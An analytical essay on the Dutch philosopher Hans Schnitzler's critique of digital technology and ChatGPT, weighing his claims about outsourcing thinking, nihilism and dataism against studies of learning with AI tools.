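# Hans Schnitzler on artificial intelligence and ChatGPT

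## Who Hans Schnitzler is and where he writes about AI

Hans Schnitzler (The Hague, 1968) is a Dutch philosopher, columnist and teacher. Since the mid-2010s he has written about what digital technology does to the people who use it. For most of that time he focused on smartphones, social media and the companies that profit from their users' data. Artificial intelligence became more prominent in his work later. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, released on 30 November 2022, first appeared in his books in a revised edition in August 2023. He had already developed his main ideas as a critic of digital culture when chatbots arrived.

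### Career and outlets

*Hans Schnitzler*, a short biography from Waag, an Amsterdam institute for technology and society, lists him as a former columnist for the Dutch national daily *de Volkskrant*. It gives 1 January 2017 as the start of his regular column for Follow the Money, an investigative journalism platform. His author page at his publisher, De Bezige Bij, also titled *Hans Schnitzler*, lists essays and opinion pieces in the dailies *NRC Handelsblad* and *Trouw*, the Flemish papers *De Standaard* and *De Morgen*, and *Hard Gras*, a literary magazine about football.

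He is also a teacher, and much of his material comes from the classroom. He had worked in secondary and higher education before his first book came out in 2015. He told Montessori Magazine (2022) that the Bildung Academie in Amsterdam asked him to join after that book and a long stretch of writing alone. *Bildung* is the German word for education that forms a person rather than only teaching skills. Teachers and students set up the Academie because they thought ordinary education had become too thin. He was also teaching at the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam, where he had studied philosophy, when VU Magazine interviewed him about his 2021 book in *Suffering under the yoke of technology*.

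Schnitzler is combative in public, and he knows it. In 2019 *de Volkskrant* interviewed a college lecturer in public relations and social media, who said that what Google and Facebook offer is worth the loss of privacy. Schnitzler called the man an idiot on Twitter, got 35 retweets and ended up arguing with him on national radio. He tells this story with some self-criticism at the start of *Wij nihilisten* (Schnitzler, 2021). In the foreword he calls the book a pamphlet-like essay, at times "speculative and associative". Waag uses much the same term for his first book. Schnitzler interprets a culture, drawing mainly on Nietzsche and his own students, so his claims about cause and effect need to be checked against separate evidence.

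### The books and columns in order

*Het digitale proletariaat* ("The Digital Proletariat") appeared in early 2015. Its thesis, as Schnitzler later summarized it, was that the owners of big data in Silicon Valley were turning all of human consciousness into merchandise. Waag counts five editions of the book. *NRC*'s reviewer, quoted by De Bezige Bij, gave it four stars and called the analysis "Marxist-tinted". Schnitzler attributes part of its success to Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about mass surveillance, which he says had made people more willing to hear criticism of the information society.

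*Kleine filosofie van de digitale onthouding* ("A Small Philosophy of Digital Abstinence") followed in 2017. It describes what his students experienced when they gave up their screens for a week, an exercise he has run at the Bildung Academie since 2016. (De Bezige Bij's author page also gives 2016 for the book, but Schnitzler's foreword has 2017.) His third book, *Wij nihilisten* ("We Nihilists"), came out in 2021. In it he asks why people took so willingly to the world the technology industry built for them, and looks for the answer in nihilism, Nietzsche's name for the condition in which the highest values lose their authority. That November the programme maker Roland Duong interviewed him for a podcast and recommended the book in *Hoe vinden we onze levenslust terug in een digitale wereld?* (Duong, 2021), on the website of the Dutch broadcaster VPRO.

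The latest dated column found in a search for his name is *Empathy in times of digitisation* (Schnitzler, 2022). He wrote it for the magazine *DCSP*, and a legal website posted its opening on 22 August 2022. He begins with figures from the Dutch Public Prosecutor's Office showing a sharp rise in cases of sedition, threats and public assault. Most people attribute the rise to quarrels during the pandemic. Schnitzler adds a second cause, life online, which he thinks has opened an "almost unbridgeable empathy gap" between people. The biography under the column still lists him as a columnist for Follow the Money.

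Schnitzler published two new books in 2024, according to the list of his books on *Hans Schnitzler*, a page by the bookseller De Slegte. *Filosofie van de kroeg* ("Philosophy of the Pub") seems, judging by its title, not to be about technology. *De mens, de machine & de therapeut* ("The Human, the Machine and the Therapist") is his first book in which AI is part of the central question.

### Where AI comes in

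Schnitzler wrote about algorithms long before he wrote about chatbots. The opening chapter of *Wij nihilisten* discusses data profiling that harms minorities and people in poor neighbourhoods, algorithms that sort and standardise people as they scroll, and Google Assistant as a "digital butler". In interviews he has discussed the Dutch childcare benefits scandal more than once. The tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, partly because of automated risk scores. He told VU Magazine about the scandal, "You reduce people to the data they generate."

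All of this is AI in an older sense, software that classifies, ranks and recommends. Generative AI, which produces text, images or other material from patterns learned in large amounts of data, raises different problems. A complaint about profiling does not automatically apply to it, because a student who asks a chatbot to write an essay has chosen to use it, while a citizen who is given a risk score may never hear of it.

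Another of his older ideas applies much better to chatbots. He spoke to VU Magazine of a tendency "to outsource human ability to something outside ourselves". In a Montessori Magazine interview dated 1 November 2022, four weeks before ChatGPT came out, he said it had become tempting to outsource one's choices to technology. Neither remark is about chatbots, so applying them to chatbots is an inference, though a small one.

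ChatGPT appears in the sixth, revised edition of the abstinence book, which De Bezige Bij published in 2023 under a new title, *Digitale detox*. In the foreword, *Voorwoord bij de zesde druk* (Schnitzler, 2023), Schnitzler explains that he has worked in recent developments where needed, and gives as examples the enormous success of TikTok and the launch of "a *taalbot* [language bot] such as ChatGPT". The foreword is about screens. He cites a rise of 84 minutes a day in the screen time of primary school pupils since the pandemic, the five hours a day that young people spend on their phones, and TikTok's three million Dutch users. The three main chapters deal with switching off the smartphone, with alienation and with what he calls the attack on our attention. In 2023 he was adding ChatGPT to a book about phones, as one more product in the digital environment he had been describing for eight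 years.

*ChatGPT, een nieuwe wijk in onze oude stad*, an explanation from the Dutch publisher Boom, says that such a language bot goes through enormous quantities of text, learns to predict the next word in a sentence, and becomes so good at it that it can produce texts of its own. The software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its core is a large language model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers that computes a probability for every token that could come next. After "The capital of the Netherlands is", a well-trained model gives "Amsterdam" a high probability and "cheese" a very low one. During training the correct continuation is known, so a procedure can adjust the numbers slightly each time to make that continuation more probable, and it does this over a large part of everything people have put online. In a second round of training,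 developers use sample answers and human ratings to push the model towards replies that people find helpful. When someone then types a question, the program treats it as the beginning of a text, picks a probable next token, adds it, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Newer chatbots also search the web, operate other software and write out intermediate steps before they answer, but they still produce text token by token.

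By 2024 AI had moved from a side topic to Schnitzler's main question. The audiobook service BookBeat's description of *De mens, de machine & de therapeut* starts from a history in which humans and machines merge further and further, until people slowly turn into cyborgs. According to the description, what being human consists in matters more as people hand more of their abilities to machines. Schnitzler's central question there is what makes a human existence *menswaardig*, worthy of a human being, in times of artificial intelligence, digitalisation and robotisation. He had already wanted people to ask "what a humane existence is" in the VU Magazine interview, but there he was discussing social work placements, and he proposed sending people from Amsterdam's business district to work in debt relief for a while.

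### What there is to go on

Searches for Schnitzler's name together with Follow the Money, *NRC* and *Trouw*, and in recent news, found no column by him on AI or ChatGPT from after November 2022, so this section does not list his columns and essays on AI since then. The searches did not cover *de Volkskrant*, the weekly *De Groene Amsterdammer* or *Filosofie Magazine*, and web searches miss much of what is in newspaper and platform archives. He may well have written such columns, since it would be odd if a working columnist with his interests had not.

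The opinion pages were full of pieces about AI. In *Prachtige onbetrouwbare technologie*, an inaugural lecture at the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences, Wiggers (2025) cites examples including a 2023 piece that warned readers not to fall for the hype because ChatGPT was actually very stupid, a 2025 plea to simply refuse AI, and calls to invest in it before the Netherlands became a "digital colony".

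Schnitzler's own position is only partly documented in freely available sources. The two interviews, in VU Magazine and Montessori Magazine, are available in full, and both are about digital technology in general. Free extracts include the foreword and opening chapter of *Wij nihilisten* and the foreword and introduction of *Digitale detox*. Only the first paragraph of the 2022 column is free to read. For *Het digitale proletariaat*, the open sources are his own later summary and a few lines from reviews. For *De mens, de machine & de therapeut* there is only the bookseller's description, and for *Filosofie van de kroeg* only a title and a year.

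The available sources cover how Schnitzler thinks about technology well, but contain little of what he thinks about chatbots. In the text where he names ChatGPT himself, he gives it half a sentence, and only a description of the book that deals most directly with AI is openly available. Claims about his view of ChatGPT therefore need care, because he is usually arguing something about outsourcing or data that seems to apply to ChatGPT.

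### Humanist critique

Schnitzler's approach could be called "humanist critique", since he judges a technology by what it does to human abilities and to people's understanding of themselves. In the introduction to *Digitale detox*, he asks how well life in a digital environment fits human values such as self-determination and the capacity to act. In the Montessori Magazine interview, he discusses adaptive learning systems, which are programs that adjust exercises to each pupil's results. Evaluations of these systems usually check whether pupils get better at arithmetic, whereas Schnitzler looks at how the systems affect pupils and teachers. He says that their design favours self-reliance and individualisation, even though they seem neutral, and that a teacher who sits behind a dashboard as if in a cockpit may notice less of what moves a pupil. He grants that digital teaching materials can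 help, but thinks a school should start from its own values rather than from the technology.

Others in the Netherlands approach AI in a similar way. In the foreword to *AI Ergo Sum*, an essay collection from Tilburg University, Hannah van den Bosch writes about the importance of Bildung in a time of AI and asks who people are becoming now that AI takes part in their thinking and decisions.

This kind of critique has a large advantage over the complaint that ChatGPT is stupid, because it doesn't go out of date when the software improves. Progress since 2023 has undercut much of the criticism based on chatbots' silly mistakes, but if anything it gives more reason to worry that students will stop learning to write. The critique is harder to test, though, because showing that people are losing an ability requires measuring it over time, both in people who use chatbots and in people who don't.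 Schnitzler instead draws on the experiences of students who went through the week offline. He estimates that about two hundred have done so, and he interviewed fifteen of them in depth. Those interviews can reveal a lot about what it is like to be without a phone, but they can't settle how chatbots affect people's thinking.

Schnitzler's own view of technology also creates a philosophical difficulty for him. In *Wij nihilisten* he calls the human being a technologically conditioned animal and writes that all human achievements are ultimately technological. He told Montessori Magazine that technology is both a poison and a medicine. If so, people have always handed abilities to their tools, mostly to their benefit, and the fact that a machine now does something a person used to do is not in itself an objection to it. He needs a way to distinguish the abilities a person can give up without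 much loss from those that a life worthy of a human being depends on.

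## Handing thinking and other abilities to machines

Outsourcing, *uitbesteden* in Schnitzler's Dutch, means letting a machine do something that a person would otherwise do with their own abilities, such as writing, remembering or judging. A calculator does this as much as a chatbot does. Schnitzler thinks that some outsourcing costs people more than they notice. He has not set the argument out step by step in his openly available texts, but his interviews, a column and the description of his 2024 book suggest this reconstruction:

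1. People hand more and more of their abilities to machines.
2. Abilities that people stop using weaken.
3. Some of these abilities belong to a life worthy of a human being.
4. So the convenience of outsourcing can cost people something essential.

### What he states and what he leaves unsaid

Schnitzler is most explicit about people handing over more and more to machines. BookBeat's description of *De mens, de machine & de therapeut* treats this as a given. In VU Magazine, he attributes it to people's own urge to outsource, together with a wish for control, predictability and a life without friction. In his view, the technology industry exploits this urge but didn't create it.

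In his column on empathy, Schnitzler (2022) comes closest to saying that unused abilities weaken. He follows the American psychologist Sherry Turkle, who holds that people are rapidly unlearning the art of conversation because laptops and phones come between them. Because they talk less, they get worse at recognizing what moves another person. His main example is a school in upstate New York that consulted Turkle, where the dean thought twelve-year-olds were excluding other children the way eight-year-olds would. He adds that people who hear only their own opinions online lose the ability to tolerate other ones. These claims concern screens and empathy. Extending them to chatbots, and to writing and reasoning, is an inference that the argument depends on.

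The column ends with a warning that human dignity is at stake, and the worthy life is the central question of the 2024 book. Neither the column nor the book's description lists the abilities that such a life depends on.

Schnitzler's argument also depends on the unstated premise that people don't get something equally good in return. A pupil who stops doing long division may spend the time on geometry. Schnitzler told VU Magazine that technologies strengthen capacities people already have, and that a smartphone gives them more opportunities to communicate. So on his account, a smartphone lets people communicate more but makes them worse at conversation. These claims are consistent, because having more opportunities to communicate is different from being good at it, but he has to weigh the loss against the gain in each case.

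Schnitzler's remark in the same interview that "we do lose something vital" is about meeting through screens, which uses only a few of the senses. He was amazed that most of his students preferred online lectures, and asked what would happen if they missed meeting the love of their life on the way to the university. Missing such a meeting would be a real loss, but it wouldn't weaken an ability.

### Technology in therapy

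In *De mens, de machine & de therapeut*, Schnitzler uses history to examine why our culture wants machines. According to BookBeat, he invites the reader into *technotherapie* to find out where people's fascination with technology comes from and which fears and dreams life in cyberspace addresses. He also asks whether people are turning into robots, and whether the difference between real and fake still means anything in a world of deepfakes.

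Schnitzler has used the medical image before. His 2017 book on digital abstinence opens with a passage by the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk, who compares diagnosing an age to interpreting a patient's alarming symptoms in a way that still allows the thought of a cure. In the foreword to *Wij nihilisten*, Schnitzler says he didn't want to preach cultural pessimism and was trying to face "our own demons".

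Therapy fits his view of the cause, because if people outsource out of a wish for life without friction, taking away one product won't remove the wish. But knowing where a wish comes from isn't enough to know whether satisfying it is harmful. Someone may buy a dishwasher out of a neurotic need for control and suffer no harm from using it. Finding out whether a student who gives in to ChatGPT becomes a worse writer requires measurement.

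### A week offline

Schnitzler's own evidence comes from the digital detox, a week offline that he assigns his students. In *Kleine filosofie van de digitale onthouding*, Schnitzler (2017) reports that *echt* ("real") would be by far the largest word in a word cloud of his fifteen interviews. Bedrooms and public spaces felt more real during the week, and conversations felt more real and deeper. One student described "a pure state of being".

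Anne, a first-year student of public administration, went to a concert that week. She usually posted such evenings on Instagram and Snapchat, and after the lights went down she kept worrying about how she would share this one. Then the worry gave way to relief. "And now I was just really *there*, at the concert!" she told him.

In *Voorwoord bij de zesde druk* Schnitzler adds that he used to have to persuade some students, but that later groups, since the pandemic, have been eager to start. More of them also buy a simple phone afterwards that does little besides calls and text messages. Stijn Out, one of the first participants, read a draft of the book and emailed Schnitzler that he had removed Instagram, Snapchat and his email app within the hour.

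These accounts reveal habits that are hard to notice while one has them, such as Anne's reflex to share, but they are poor evidence that machines weaken abilities. Schnitzler had no control group and didn't test what students could do before and after the week. The participants had chosen an academy devoted to self-development, and their interviewer was the teacher who had set the exercise. He compares their enthusiasm with that of astronauts who rediscover gravity, which suggests that some of their enthusiasm came from the contrast and would have worn off. Anne's story is even slight evidence against a lost ability, because she got her attention back during one concert.

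The interviews apparently also date from before chatbots were in common use, since the 2017 edition already mentions fifteen interviews, out of what was then just over a hundred students.

### An essay written three ways

A student's essay shows more directly what a person might lose. Suppose a student has to write 1,500 words on whether economics meets Karl Popper's demand that a scientific theory rule something out. He has to read, choose a position, order his reasons, put them into sentences and notice where the argument fails.

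If he writes alone, he practises all of this. He loses no ability, though he may overlook mistakes that a reader would have caught.

A student who writes a draft and then asks a chatbot to identify its weakest step hands over part of the task of finding faults. If the chatbot says he has treated all of economics as forecasting, he can practise judgement by working out whether that is fair, much as he would with a teacher's comment. If he accepts every correction without thinking, he gets no practice at finding faults himself. In Vox's *How AI is turning education upside down*, a student named Braster describes the more careful approach. Preparing for an exam, he asked ChatGPT to explain Popper's view of the social sciences, summarised the answer in his own words and asked whether the summary was accurate.

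If the chatbot writes the essay, the student practises hardly anything except phrasing a request. An experienced writer loses little by skipping one essay, but a beginner misses the training that would have developed his ability to write in the first place. Braster suspects that many students use ChatGPT mainly this way, to save time.

Bas Haring, a philosopher in Leiden, thinks that teachers should not forbid students to outsource part of their thinking. Erasmus Magazine's *‘You’re basically stupid if you don’t use ChatGPT’* describes his experiment with one student, who discussed the progress of her thesis with ChatGPT instead of with him. It went surprisingly well. But ChatGPT replaced Haring's work as a supervisor, and the student still had to write her thesis. Her case resembles the essay with a chatbot's criticism, and it is weak evidence about students who let the chatbot do the writing.

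Ronald van Raak, professor of Erasmian values, goes further than Schnitzler does in his open texts. "Writing is thinking," he argues in Erasmus Magazine's *ChatGPT teaches us not to think*. Writers see their thoughts written down and have to reconsider what they think, which is why a blank screen is so hard to face. In his view, a chatbot can't do this rethinking for anyone, because it calculates a new text from pieces that other people conceived and wrote.

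The slogan is too strong if taken literally, since people also think in conversation or on a walk. Van Raak's reassurance that a chatbot could not write a thesis now looks wrong too. His better point is that even if a program writes an excellent thesis, the student who hands it in has not had to find out what he thinks. Schnitzler's argument needs this point, because it explains why writing might matter more than other chores that people give to machines.

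Plato made a similar complaint about writing. In the *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who refuses to praise the invention of letters because it will "introduce forgetfulness into the soul of those who learn it" (quoted in DisAssemble's *We aren’t becoming “dumber” because of Google*, 2018). People took up writing anyway, and philosophy benefited, so why should anyone take the same alarm seriously now?

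One answer is that the king may have been right about memory, since people who can look a poem up have less reason to learn it by heart. If so, unused abilities do weaken, and the lesson of the story is that this one was worth giving up for what writing made possible. Schnitzler then has to show that composing and judging are different from reciting. One plausible difference is that a chatbot comes up with the words, while a scroll only keeps words that someone has thought of. The king also complains, in a remark people quote less often, that pupils will seem wise without being so, which fits the student with the ready-made essay rather well.

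### What the studies measured

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested something close to this in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025). Nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish secondary school took part in four ninety-minute mathematics sessions. In each, a teacher went over the material, the pupils practised, and then they took an exam without aids. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to practise in one of three ways. One group had only their book and notes. A second could also use a plain chat program running on GPT-4. A third had a tutoring version, which used the teachers' input to give hints and had instructions not to give away the answer.

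During practice, pupils with the plain chatbot scored 48 per cent higher than those with books, and pupils with the tutor scored 127 per cent higher. In the exam, the plain-chatbot group scored 17 per cent lower than pupils who had never had AI, while the tutor group did about as well as the pupils without AI. Many pupils with the plain version had just asked for the answer. They also didn't think they had learned less, which is close to what the king feared.

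For *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, also from 2025, Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues asked 54 adults from universities around Boston to write short essays in three sessions. One group used ChatGPT, one used a search engine and one used no tools, while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. Signals from different parts of the brain were least connected in the ChatGPT group and most connected in the group without tools. After the first essay, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a sentence from it, compared with only two people in each of the other groups.

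The measurements don't prove that people who rely on machines lose the ability to reason, although newspapers reported them that way. Someone in a lift uses their leg muscles less than someone on the stairs, but can still walk. The study's evidence on lasting effects comes from a fourth session, in which people who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and people who had used no tools wrote with it. The former ChatGPT users showed weaker connectivity than practised unaided writers, and those who had started without tools remembered more of their text. Only eighteen people came back for that session, nine in each group, so the result would need to be tested in a larger study. The difficulty with quoting is more convincing evidence, and it supports van Raak's point that people hardly know a text they have not had to think out.

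A newer experiment had a similar result to the Turkish one. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (January 2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 mostly junior programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the assisted group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67. The assisted group was not significantly faster either. Within that group, people who asked for explanations or put conceptual questions to the assistant tended to score better than people who let it write the code. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so the better scores may partly reflect existing differences between them.

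All three studies are about people learning or producing something new, whereas Schnitzler's premise, as reconstructed, is about abilities people already have. The closest evidence on such abilities comes from medicine, and it concerns a program that recognises images. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of patients before the system was introduced and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, and the patients or the workload may also have changed, so the result is only suggestive.

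So the premise needs rewording. There is fairly good evidence that people fail to develop abilities when a machine does the practising. It is plausible, but much less certain, that they also lose abilities they already have. The tutor in the Turkish school shows that the harm depends on how people use the machine, which supports Schnitzler's idea of a better relationship with technology more than rejecting it altogether.

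### Whether the tool is part of the mind

One objection would undercut both the argument and the exams. Schnitzler speaks of outsourcing ability to something *outside* ourselves, but Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that the mind can extend beyond the skull. They imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to know in a notebook. To visit a museum, he looks up the address in the notebook, just as Inga, who has a healthy memory, recalls it. Since the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, they conclude that it is part of his mind. Curtis (2018), in *Google isn’t just a search engine*, applies the idea to Google and holds that such things become as much a part of our minds as "neurons and synapses".

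On this view, a pupil and a chatbot have an ability together, so the pupil has not lost it. Testing the pupil without the chatbot is like testing Otto without his notebook, and a low score would not show that the notebook is bad for him.

Clark and Chalmers set conditions, however. Otto always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily, trusts it automatically, and wrote down the contents himself because he had accepted them. They were unsure whether the last condition is necessary. A chatbot's reply usually fails it because the information is new to the reader. In the Turkish experiment, automatic trust would also have been a mistake, since the plain chatbot's answers were right only about half the time. This second objection gets weaker as models improve, and they are now far better at school mathematics. But the chatbot still belongs to a company, which can change or withdraw it.

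Someone who accepts the idea of the extended mind can still ask which part of it does the judging. If the program supplies the conclusion and the person only passes it on, the two together may perform very well, but the person has little to do with the thinking. Schnitzler is concerned with that person's life, so the pair's good results don't settle his concern.

### What would make this step different

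According to BookBeat, Schnitzler holds that people have been merging with machines throughout history. If so, the lives he wants to protect are a product of that merging. This makes it harder for him to argue against handing thinking to machines, because he has to explain why he draws the line there and not at the printing press.

The speed of the change is a weak objection on its own. Fast change makes it harder for schools to adjust, which is a reason to go slower but not to think the outcome is bad. The range of tasks a chatbot can do is a stronger objection. A calculator takes over arithmetic but leaves its user to decide what to calculate and why, while a chatbot will take on almost any task that people do in words, including choosing a topic, weighing reasons and judging the result. People used to spend the time they saved by outsourcing one mental task on another, but now the same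 program can do that other task too.

The distinction Schnitzler needs may be between the abilities people use to decide what to hand over to machines and their other abilities. A student can let a machine check his spelling, look up dates or even draft a paragraph, but unless he has learned to judge an argument, he can't tell when to take the work back. Self-determination and the capacity to act, two of the values by which Schnitzler measures digital life, require this kind of ability. He told VU Magazine that he sometimes fears people will become robots who listen dutifully to "algorithmic oracles" and check an app to see how they slept. Drawing the line at judgement is an inference from these remarks, since the description of the 2024 book contains no such criterion.

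Drawing the line there makes his argument narrower and stronger. He can let long division and memorising poems go without much regret. He can also accept the chatbot as a critic, if the student has written a draft first and argues back. His objection then applies to essays the machine writes for someone who is still learning to think, and the experiments on learning support it. It applies less clearly to a practised writer who has the machine write a dull report, because nobody has yet shown that such a person's judgement declines.

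## Why the promises of technology convince people: nihilism, data and AI hype

Judging for oneself is tiring, and Schnitzler thinks many people would gladly stop doing it. In *Wij nihilisten* he asks how a small group of technology entrepreneurs, within barely fifteen years of the first iPhone in 2007, built surroundings that feel to most people like "a second skin". He answers provisionally that the entrepreneurs offer a world their customers already wanted. He writes that their dreams are essentially ours, which makes digital life primarily a human problem and only secondarily a technical one.

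When Duong recommended the book, he put the question differently, asking how a "digital charlatan" like Mark Zuckerberg could overwhelm us so. The word "charlatan" implies deception, but on Schnitzler's account Zuckerberg hardly had to deceive people.

### The lecturer's sum

The first example is Piet Hein Coebergh, the lecturer in PR and social media whom Schnitzler called an idiot on Twitter. Coebergh had said that giving up privacy was pretty reasonable in exchange for what Google and Facebook offer. On the radio he added that he tracked his daughters with his smartphone and was "exceptionally satisfied" with this. He thought these products make us more happy than sad.

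Schnitzler objects that Coebergh leaves out minorities and people in poor neighbourhoods, whom data profiling harms without their consent. Anyone who believes in adding up happiness can accept this objection and include these people's happiness in the total.

He also objects to adding up pros and cons. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that brings the greatest happiness to the greatest number. According to Schnitzler, smartphone users have absorbed this principle without noticing and look for happiness in convenience, speed and a life without friction, so whatever delivers these seems justified. He admits that he is putting it cynically, and his account is unfair to utilitarianism. The utilitarian John Stuart Mill, who thought it better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied, would have found Coebergh's idea of happiness rather narrow. Still, Schnitzler shows that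 somebody has to decide what counts as a pro, which is easy to miss in a list of pros and cons.

### From the death of God to the nerd

Nietzsche used "nihilism" to describe what happens to a whole culture when its highest values lose their authority, whereas in everyday speech a nihilist is someone who believes in nothing. According to a Full Stop review of a book on nihilism by the philosopher Nolen Gertz, Nietzsche also used the word for how people react when they find life meaningless. Schnitzler is mostly interested in this reaction. Gertz had already applied Nietzsche to technology while working at the University of Twente, and LSE Business Review's *Nihilism and Technology* (2018) praises him for asking more than whether a given thing is good or bad.

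Schnitzler traces the appeal of technology to the decline of religion. People once believed that God had laid down what was good. Without that belief, values have no foundation and no longer bind people together, and nobody can say what life is for. People can't live with that emptiness for long. They could create their own values, but Nietzsche thought Christianity had dulled this ability and made them docile, so they look for a new idol. Schnitzler writes that their favorite is *technè*, practical know-how, which comes with the promise that we can become gods ourselves.

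People who put their faith in technology have modest wishes. Nietzsche called such people "last men", who want experiences only if they are painless and believe they have discovered happiness. They mainly value safety, health and comfort, and they expect technology to solve every problem. Schnitzler's example is the "appathon" of April 2020, when the Dutch health ministry had developers present seven apps for tracing coronavirus infections over a single weekend, none of which was good enough.

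The nerd belongs to what Schnitzler calls a "virtual class" of computer scientists, system builders and game developers. He proposes an autopsy of the nerd's soul because he expects to find everyone else's wishes there in concentrated form, especially their wishes for control and convenience. De Bezige Bij's *We Nihilists* summarizes this as "In fact, we are all nerds." Schnitzler partly includes himself. He has no smartphone, but he admitted to VU Magazine that he keeps ending up on Twitter on his computer.

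In early 2017, as Donald Trump entered the White House, Schnitzler was rereading *Nihilisme en cultuur* by the Dutch sociologist Johan Goudsblom. He saw in Trump a total indifference to truth and morality, and he thinks digital life sharpens this side of nihilism. This fits awkwardly with the last men, who trust figures and so presumably care whether the figures are right. Perhaps people consult numbers mainly for reassurance and seldom ask how a wristband could measure what it displays. That would reconcile the two ideas, but Schnitzler doesn't say so in his foreword or opening chapter.

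The step from the death of God to the smartphone is the hardest to believe. People wanted less work and less pain long before church attendance fell, so a loss of faith isn't needed to explain the appeal of convenience. The science journalist Mols (2026), in *Terwijl het Westen zich zorgen maakt over AI*, writes that in much of the global South AI has quietly become a tool that simply works. Many of those countries are deeply religious. Schnitzler says he is writing about something in Western culture, so they don't contradict him, but his account doesn't explain why the same products succeed elsewhere.

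His claim about shared wishes does not depend on the history, because the nerd and the commuter may want the same things for reasons that have little to do with Nietzsche.

### Steps, sleep and judgement

Schnitzler's *datamens*, or data-human, is a modern version of Nietzsche's last man who lives and understands himself through the data he produces. This way of living rests on what Schnitzler calls dataism, the belief that life can be captured in numbers and managed with spreadsheets. The data-human celebrates his freedom while letting algorithms steer him. He is also proud of his individuality, but he expresses it through the ready-made formats of a social media platform, which make him look like everybody else.

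The "algorithmic oracles" Schnitzler fears people will obey perform small tasks. Besides the sleep app, he mentioned the target of 10,000 steps a day in VU Magazine. That target goes back to a Japanese pedometer of the 1960s whose name meant "ten-thousand-step meter", so someone who goes for a walk late at night to reach it is following an old sales idea.

The sleep app tells its user something she could have felt for herself. Dimitri Gavriloff and colleagues tested the effect of such reports in *Sham sleep feedback delivered via actigraphy biases daytime symptom reports in people with insomnia* (2018). They gave people with insomnia a wrist device and then showed them invented results. Participants who were told they had slept badly felt less alert during the day than those who were told they had slept well. This is close to what Schnitzler fears, although people with insomnia probably worry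 more about their sleep than most users do.

Schnitzler does not define judgement in his openly available texts. He spoke to Montessori Magazine about the ability to will, think and feel for oneself, and said that children should investigate which values they find important, since values are not "set in concrete" and change with place and stage of life. In VU Magazine he recommended building up a "register of values" and then looking at technology in light of it. One can infer from these remarks that to judge is to decide a particular case by what one has found to matter, while staying open to having been wrong about what matters.

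By that definition, following a score is not judging, because somebody else has already chosen what to measure and where the threshold lies. The person who obeys the score never asks whether it-measures what matters today. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum made a similar distinction in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason: From Judgment to Calculation*. After seeing how people responded to ELIZA, his chatbot of the 1960s, he concluded that people approach AI with too much respect even though they don't understand it, as Marlies van Eck recalls in *Algorithms are a magic show*.

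People can still find a score useful if they use their own judgment. For example, a man with a weak heart might decide to walk more after talking to his doctor, buy a step counter, and ignore it when he has flu. He sees the same number as the man circling the block at eleven, but he would notice a good reason to disregard it. Schnitzler's objection to obeying numbers therefore hardly applies to merely using them.

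Chatbots complicate this, and Schnitzler's texts give no guidance here. Unlike a step counter, which only shows a figure, a chatbot can give reasons that users can check, which leaves more room for judgement. But users can easily mistake fluent reasons for their own, and if they accept them unchecked, they may wrongly feel that they have exercised their own judgement.

### Blaming the owners, blaming the users

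Six years before *Wij nihilisten*, Schnitzler put more of the blame on the industry in *Het digitale proletariaat*. In BookBeat's description of the book, information processors have replaced factory workers, the owners of big data have replaced industrialists, and megaservers have replaced machines. The digital proletarian's whole consciousness, including his friendships and fantasies, has become merchandise. He risks losing both his capacity to act and his knowledge of how to live.

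The comparison with the factory is vivid but inexact. Marx's worker sells his labour for a wage, and the factory owner keeps part of the value that labour produces. Someone scrolling through TikTok gets no wage and isn't obviously working, so it is unclear what the platform's owner takes from him. Theorists have struggled with this question. In *A Digital Age Without Proletarians*, Broca (2017) discusses Mariano Zukerfeld's attempt to rebuild the critique of capitalism around knowledge instead of labour, and finds that it lacks a convincing theory of value. Schnitzler doesn't need such a theory if he claims only that companies make money by capturing attention and selling access to it, as Facebook plainly does.

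Schnitzler's economic and cultural explanations fit together reasonably well, because companies can only sell technology that people want. He never dropped the economic criticism. In *Wij nihilisten* he says that criticism of the "techno-industrial complex" remains necessary, but that the critics overlook the motives of ordinary users, who are both the product of this culture and the people who drive it on. In *Voorwoord bij de zesde druk* he mentions that others have compared TikTok's algorithm to crack. In the Montessori Magazine interview he gives both explanations. He says the problem is the "perverse" revenue models, not the phone. Asked next why people are so careless with their data, he answers that they have freed themselves from church and parental authority, now have to think for themselves, and find that hard.

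The *NRC* reviewer quoted on his publisher's author page found Herbert Marcuse among the philosophers in Schnitzler's 2015 book. In *One-Dimensional Man* (1964), Marcuse argued that industrial society produces many of the needs that it then satisfies, so that people recognise themselves in their possessions. If he was right, people's desire for what Silicon Valley sells doesn't absolve its companies, which may have created that desire.

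The explanations imply different remedies. If revenue models cause the damage, a ban on tracking or a paid service without advertising should end much of it. If the wish for ease causes it, people will let even a paid service think and decide for them. Chatbots are a rough test, since many users pay for a subscription and still leave their essays and decisions to the chatbot. This somewhat supports *Wij nihilisten*, which points to the wish for ease, though a company with subscribers also has reason to make its users dependent on it.

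### Useful for what?

A simpler explanation is that people use these products because they are useful. In *That's Why I Happily Write With My Chatbot*, the linguist Marc van Oostendorp (2024) is still astonished by what chatbots can do and uses one in his daily work. He argues that this benefits both the writer and the reader. Nihilism is not needed to explain his enthusiasm, just as it is not needed to explain why a lost traveller uses a phone map to save half an hour.

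Schnitzler accepts most of the facts here. He told VU Magazine that people know the downside of technology but keep using it as long as they feel it is optimising their lives. He could reply that calling something useful is incomplete until someone says what it is useful for. Van Oostendorp can say, because he knows what he wants from a text, while the data-human can say at most that things go faster. Both explanations may therefore be true, of different people or of the same person at different times. Schnitzler doesn't indicate how many people are like van Oostendorp.

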